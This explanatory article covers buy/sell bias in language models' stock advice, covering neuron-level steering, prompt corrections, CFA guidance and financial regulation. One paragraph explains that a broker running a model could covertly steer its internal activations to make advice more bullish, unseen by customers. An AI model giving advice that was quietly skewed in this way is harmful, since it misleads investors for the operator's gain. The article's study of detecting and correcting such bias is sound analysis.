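A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer calculates thousands of numbers called neurons. Park and colleagues found that changing a single neuron could turn most of the five models they tested from nearly always buying to nearly always selling. They call the chosen neuron a dial.

To find it, they calculated how much a tiny change in each neuron would shift the model's preference for "buy" over "sell", and kept the most influential neurons as candidates. They split the 427 companies from the balanced test into two groups. They used the first group to work out how much to add to each candidate to reach a range of target preference scores. They then applied the same amounts to the second group and chose the neuron that came closest to the targets. In Qwen3-8B, the best neuron typically missed the target by 0.04 on a scale from −1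 (always sell) to 1 (always buy).

Once they had chosen a neuron, they added a fixed amount to it for every piece of text the model read or wrote. The prompt and the model's trained weights stayed the same. These are the results when they aimed for a score of zero:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 | −0.03 | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | −0.01 | 29.6% |
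| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 21.1% |

Gemma 4 12B and Mistral Small already scored close to zero, so they needed no adjustment.

The adjustment changed 21% of the DeepSeek model's decisions, although switching about 4% from "buy" to "sell" would have been enough to lower the score that much. Roughly 13% must therefore have switched from "buy" to "sell" and 8% from "sell" to "buy". This model reasons before it answers, and a small change in that reasoning can lead to a different conclusion. In one example about Exxon Mobil, the reasoning with and without the adjustment was identical for the first 831 characters, then diverged and ended in opposite recommendations.

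A model could also score zero by ignoring the evidence and choosing at random. To rule this out, Park and colleagues varied the mix of arguments from all negative to all positive and fitted a curve to the answers:

Preference score = tanh(k × (x − δ))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and x is the balance of the evidence, which is 0 when both sides are equal. The model buys and sells equally often when x equals δ, and k measures how sharply it reacts to the evidence. In Qwen3-8B, the adjustment moved δ from −0.35 to 0.02. Before the adjustment, the model was undecided only when the negative arguments outweighed the positive ones. The value of k rose slightly, from 1.8 to 2.0, so the model still responded to the evidence.

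### What else the adjustment changed

Park and colleagues checked for damage with seven standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic, reading and finance. The largest fall in any score was 1.6 percentage points, and no fall was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, rose by 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 points as the researchers made the model progressively less inclined to buy. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy also rose, but by less. The neuron may therefore affect how sceptical these models are in general, not only their views on stocks.

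The adjustment also changed what Qwen3-8B searched for. In a research task, the model wrote search queries about a company's latest earnings call, chose four passages to read and wrote a short memo with a recommendation. After the researchers adjusted it to be neutral, the share of queries for bad news rose by 88%, and the share of negative statements in the chosen passages rose by 41%. A built-in preference can thus make the evidence one-sided before the model weighs it, and correcting only the final answer would not fix that.

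The adjustment needed for neutrality in this task was three times as large as in the balanced test. A company using the method would have to recalibrate it for each task and after each change of model. The method would still have an advantage over a written instruction. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B in the system prompt to be bearish, the effect faded as they lengthened the prompt from about 550 to 16,000 word pieces, while the effect of adjusting the neuron stayed steady.

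Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't do this, because it requires access to the model's internal calculations. The companies that run the models could, and the same method can also make a model less neutral. A broker that earns money from trading could make a model more bullish, and its customers would see only an ordinary, well-argued answer.

### What CFA Institute advises professionals

CFA Institute's September 2026 guidance covers the whole investment decision process. An investment firm can't remove the biases a model learned in training, but it can control the model's data, sources and steps. CFA Institute therefore recommends that firms use prompt templates to ask for both the positive and the negative view, fix the list of sources and steps, and have a person review the work at checkpoints.

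It tested only some of its recommendations, all of them on framing, but other studies provide evidence on several of the rest:

| Measure | CFA Institute's own test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Define framing bias in the prompt | Little effect | – |
| Have a person rewrite the prompt to show both sides | Largest reduction | Stating both probabilities greatly reduced changes in advice (Zhang, Cui and colleagues) |
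| Have a separate model find and rewrite one-sided prompts | Worked in most cases | – |
| Hide company names and dates | None | Hiding names reduced the leaning in three models and increased it in two (Park and colleagues) |
| Compare models from different providers | None | Three models' errors were almost identical (Zhang) |
| Have a person review important decisions | None | Review did not improve accuracy across the Spanish index (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk) |
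| Look beyond famous companies | None | – |

CFA Institute's February post on attention bias advises investors to regularly extend their searches to companies and industries that get little coverage.

CFA Institute calls human oversight the most effective safeguard, but its experiment supports this only for people rewriting the questions. Most firms probably take human review to mean checking the answers, which the people in the experiment did not do. A one-sided question is fairly easy to spot. For example, a prompt that mentions only the clients a manager lost clearly leaves out the ones who stayed. A biased answer is harder to spot because the reviewer would need to know what an unbiased one looks like.

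The separate screening model is faster than a person, but CFA Institute warns firms to verify its judgements too. A screen for framing might also miss an analyst's opinion in a long report. Hu and Zhao tried to remove such opinions by deleting subjective sentences.

The guidance also covers accountability. Firms should decide in advance which decisions need a person's approval, record who gave it, and keep enough evidence to reconstruct the decision later. These steps don't make the model less biased, but they help establish what went wrong and who was responsible.

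### Corrections that create new biases

Telling a model to be unbiased can have the opposite effect. Park and colleagues compared their adjustment with three changes to the prompt. The first told the model what earlier tests had found about its leaning and asked it to weigh both sides evenly. The second gave it the role of a quantitative analyst with no preference for buying or selling. The third removed the company's name. These are the preference scores:

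| Model | No correction | Told about its leaning | Neutral analyst | Name removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 | −0.55 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Small | −0.03 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The first prompt switched Llama 4 Scout from strongly favoring buying to strongly favoring selling. Mistral Small had no leaning without the prompt but recommended buying in every trial with it. Without the table, a user who added such an instruction could not tell whether it had helped.

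Removing the company's name eliminated almost all of Llama 4 Scout's leaning but left most of Qwen3-8B's. Qwen3-8B apparently tends to say "buy" whatever the company. Hiding names should still help when a model prefers Apple to a less famous company with the same figures, but this test can't show that because it measured only the average leaning.

Fine-tuning is another option. Park and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gao, Jiang and Yan in which extra training reduced models' tendency to assume that recent returns will continue and improved forecasts on data the models had not seen. However, fine-tuning fixes the model to one target, so developers have to repeat it to change the target.

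### Why an unbiased model can still give bad advice

Nobody knows what the right preference score is. Park and colleagues chose zero because it means equal numbers of buys and sells on balanced evidence, but they say this isn't the best investment policy. A long-term investor, for example, might reasonably prefer a score that favours buying, since share prices tend to rise over time.

A score of zero is also only an average. After the adjustment, Qwen3-8B switched from "buy" to "sell" for both JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, even though the evidence still favored neither answer. The method can't target single companies or industries either, so a model could average zero while still recommending technology companies and rejecting banks.

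Even a perfect correction might barely improve a forecast. Statisticians split the average squared error of a forecast into two parts:

Average squared error = bias² + variance of the error

Suppose a model's forecasts of a stock's monthly return are 0.9 percentage points too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. The average squared error is 0.9² + 8² = 64.81, so the typical error is about 8.05 points. Removing all of the bias would reduce it to 8.00. The correction matters more to someone who averages many forecasts, but it gives the model no new information about which stocks will do well.

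A model with no bias towards any stock may still give unsuitable advice if it has no information about the user's debts or plans. Asking a clarifying question, an approach Bakshi and colleagues tested, would help that user more than adjusting the model again.

### When is a chatbot's answer regulated advice?

Whether financial advice is regulated generally depends on who gives it and whether it is personal. In the UK, only authorised businesses may give financial advice (Insurance Journal, 2026), so a general chatbot should offer only generic guidance. The FCA says that general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit because their providers haven't set them up to help people with financial decisions. A tool that a company launches specifically to give financial advice would probably be within its remit. Two services could therefore use the same model and give the same answer, but only one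 would be regulated.

The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* He argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", given that the FCA knows people use these chatbots to make investment decisions. The FCA's position is easier to defend when a chatbot explains what a bond is than when someone gives their age, income and savings and the chatbot replies with five stocks and a percentage for each.

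*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), conducted for the FCA, similarly warned that general-purpose tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight. According to Insurance Journal, Sheldon Mills, who led the review, also said that a chatbot's recommendations may start to look like regulated advice if they are continuous and adapt to the user. According to Deloitte's summary, the FCA should examine within three to six months how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. The review came out on 6 July 2026, so that period ends in early January 2027.

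The FCA's stated approach to AI is to rely on existing frameworks. In October 2026 its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, confirmed that it would not call for AI legislation despite the risks (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)).

Under EU law, a firm's duties also depend on whether its recommendation is personal. The MiFID II directive defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about a transaction in a financial instrument, such as buying a share. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for that client or bases it on the client's circumstances. The firm must then assess whether the recommendation suits the client, and using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility. These rules clearly cover a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. They are harder to apply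 to a general chatbot whose provider doesn't claim to offer investment services.

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It excludes genuine publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to investment newsletters that gave all readers the same impersonal advice. Like a newsletter, a chatbot is open to anyone, but its answers can be highly personal. Advisers covered by the Act owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which includes giving suitable advice. Brokers have a separate duty to act in the best interest of ordinary investors when recommending securities to them.

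Mezzi, the platform in Baldinger's study, accepts a fiduciary duty for an assistant that runs on ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI makes no such promise to people who ask ChatGPT directly.

### What a user can do after bad advice

If a regulated UK adviser made a costly pension tax error, like the one Claude Haiku 4.5 made in Saturn's test, the client could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order firms to pay compensation. If the firm had gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme might pay instead. Someone who got the same wrong answer from a general chatbot could not use either service.

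In the FCA's survey of 18- to 40-year-olds, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation from the ombudsman or the compensation scheme if AI advice went wrong. In a separate survey of 5,026 users of financial services, only 40% recognised that a person who acted on investment advice from a general AI tool would have no formal recourse, as EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports.

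A user might still try to sue the provider, but the provider's terms would probably make that difficult. Anthropic has told users in its consumer terms not to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities, because the company is not a registered investment adviser. In its October 2025 usage policies, OpenAI prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence unless a suitable professional was involved. Providers revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ. But in the study by Carlin and colleagues, both companies' chatbots supplied stock portfolios every day.

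Regulated advice is not a realistic alternative to chatbots for everyone. Mills reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, while about 26% trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice. Since April 2026, UK firms have been able to offer "targeted support", which Lewis Silkin (2026) describes as guidance for a group of people instead of advice for one person. It could give people who can't afford an adviser a regulated option.

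### Do disclaimers help?

In October 2026 the FCA asked AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers to financial information and advice from their models, but it set no deadline. Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, said in a speech that AI can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*).

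Nearly all the chatbot answers that Winder and colleagues collected in 2023 already had a disclaimer. A notice that users have no right to compensation would at least correct the false belief that they do.

Knowing about a risk doesn't always change what people consider acceptable, though. In the FCA's survey of young investors, 86% understood that they need to check the sources an AI refers to, but 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on its output. Since the two figures total 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have held both views. This is only weak evidence about disclaimers, because the survey asked about opinions and didn't test one. A proper test would show a disclaimer to a random half of a platform's customers and compare what the two halves then bought.

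### When the AI places the trade

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when an AI agent can trade by itself, as Robinhood's now can. Suppose an agent sells a customer's index fund after misreading a headline. The broker may have written the instructions, another company may have supplied the model, and the customer may have approved a vague goal such as "protect my savings". The AI can't be liable because, as Mills notes, it has no legal personality and nobody can sue or prosecute it.

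The FCA says that obligations stay with a UK firm and its senior managers when the firm uses AI agents (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)). EconoTimes reports that this responsibility extends to AI services from outside suppliers, so a UK broker could not simply blame the company that built the model.

An agent that a customer brings from elsewhere is a harder case, because the broker may see only the order and not know what the customer authorised. Mills recommends a framework for identifying an agent, establishing what its owner has allowed it to do and determining who is liable for its mistakes. The FCA is working on one with the industry and AI developers but has not said when it will be ready.
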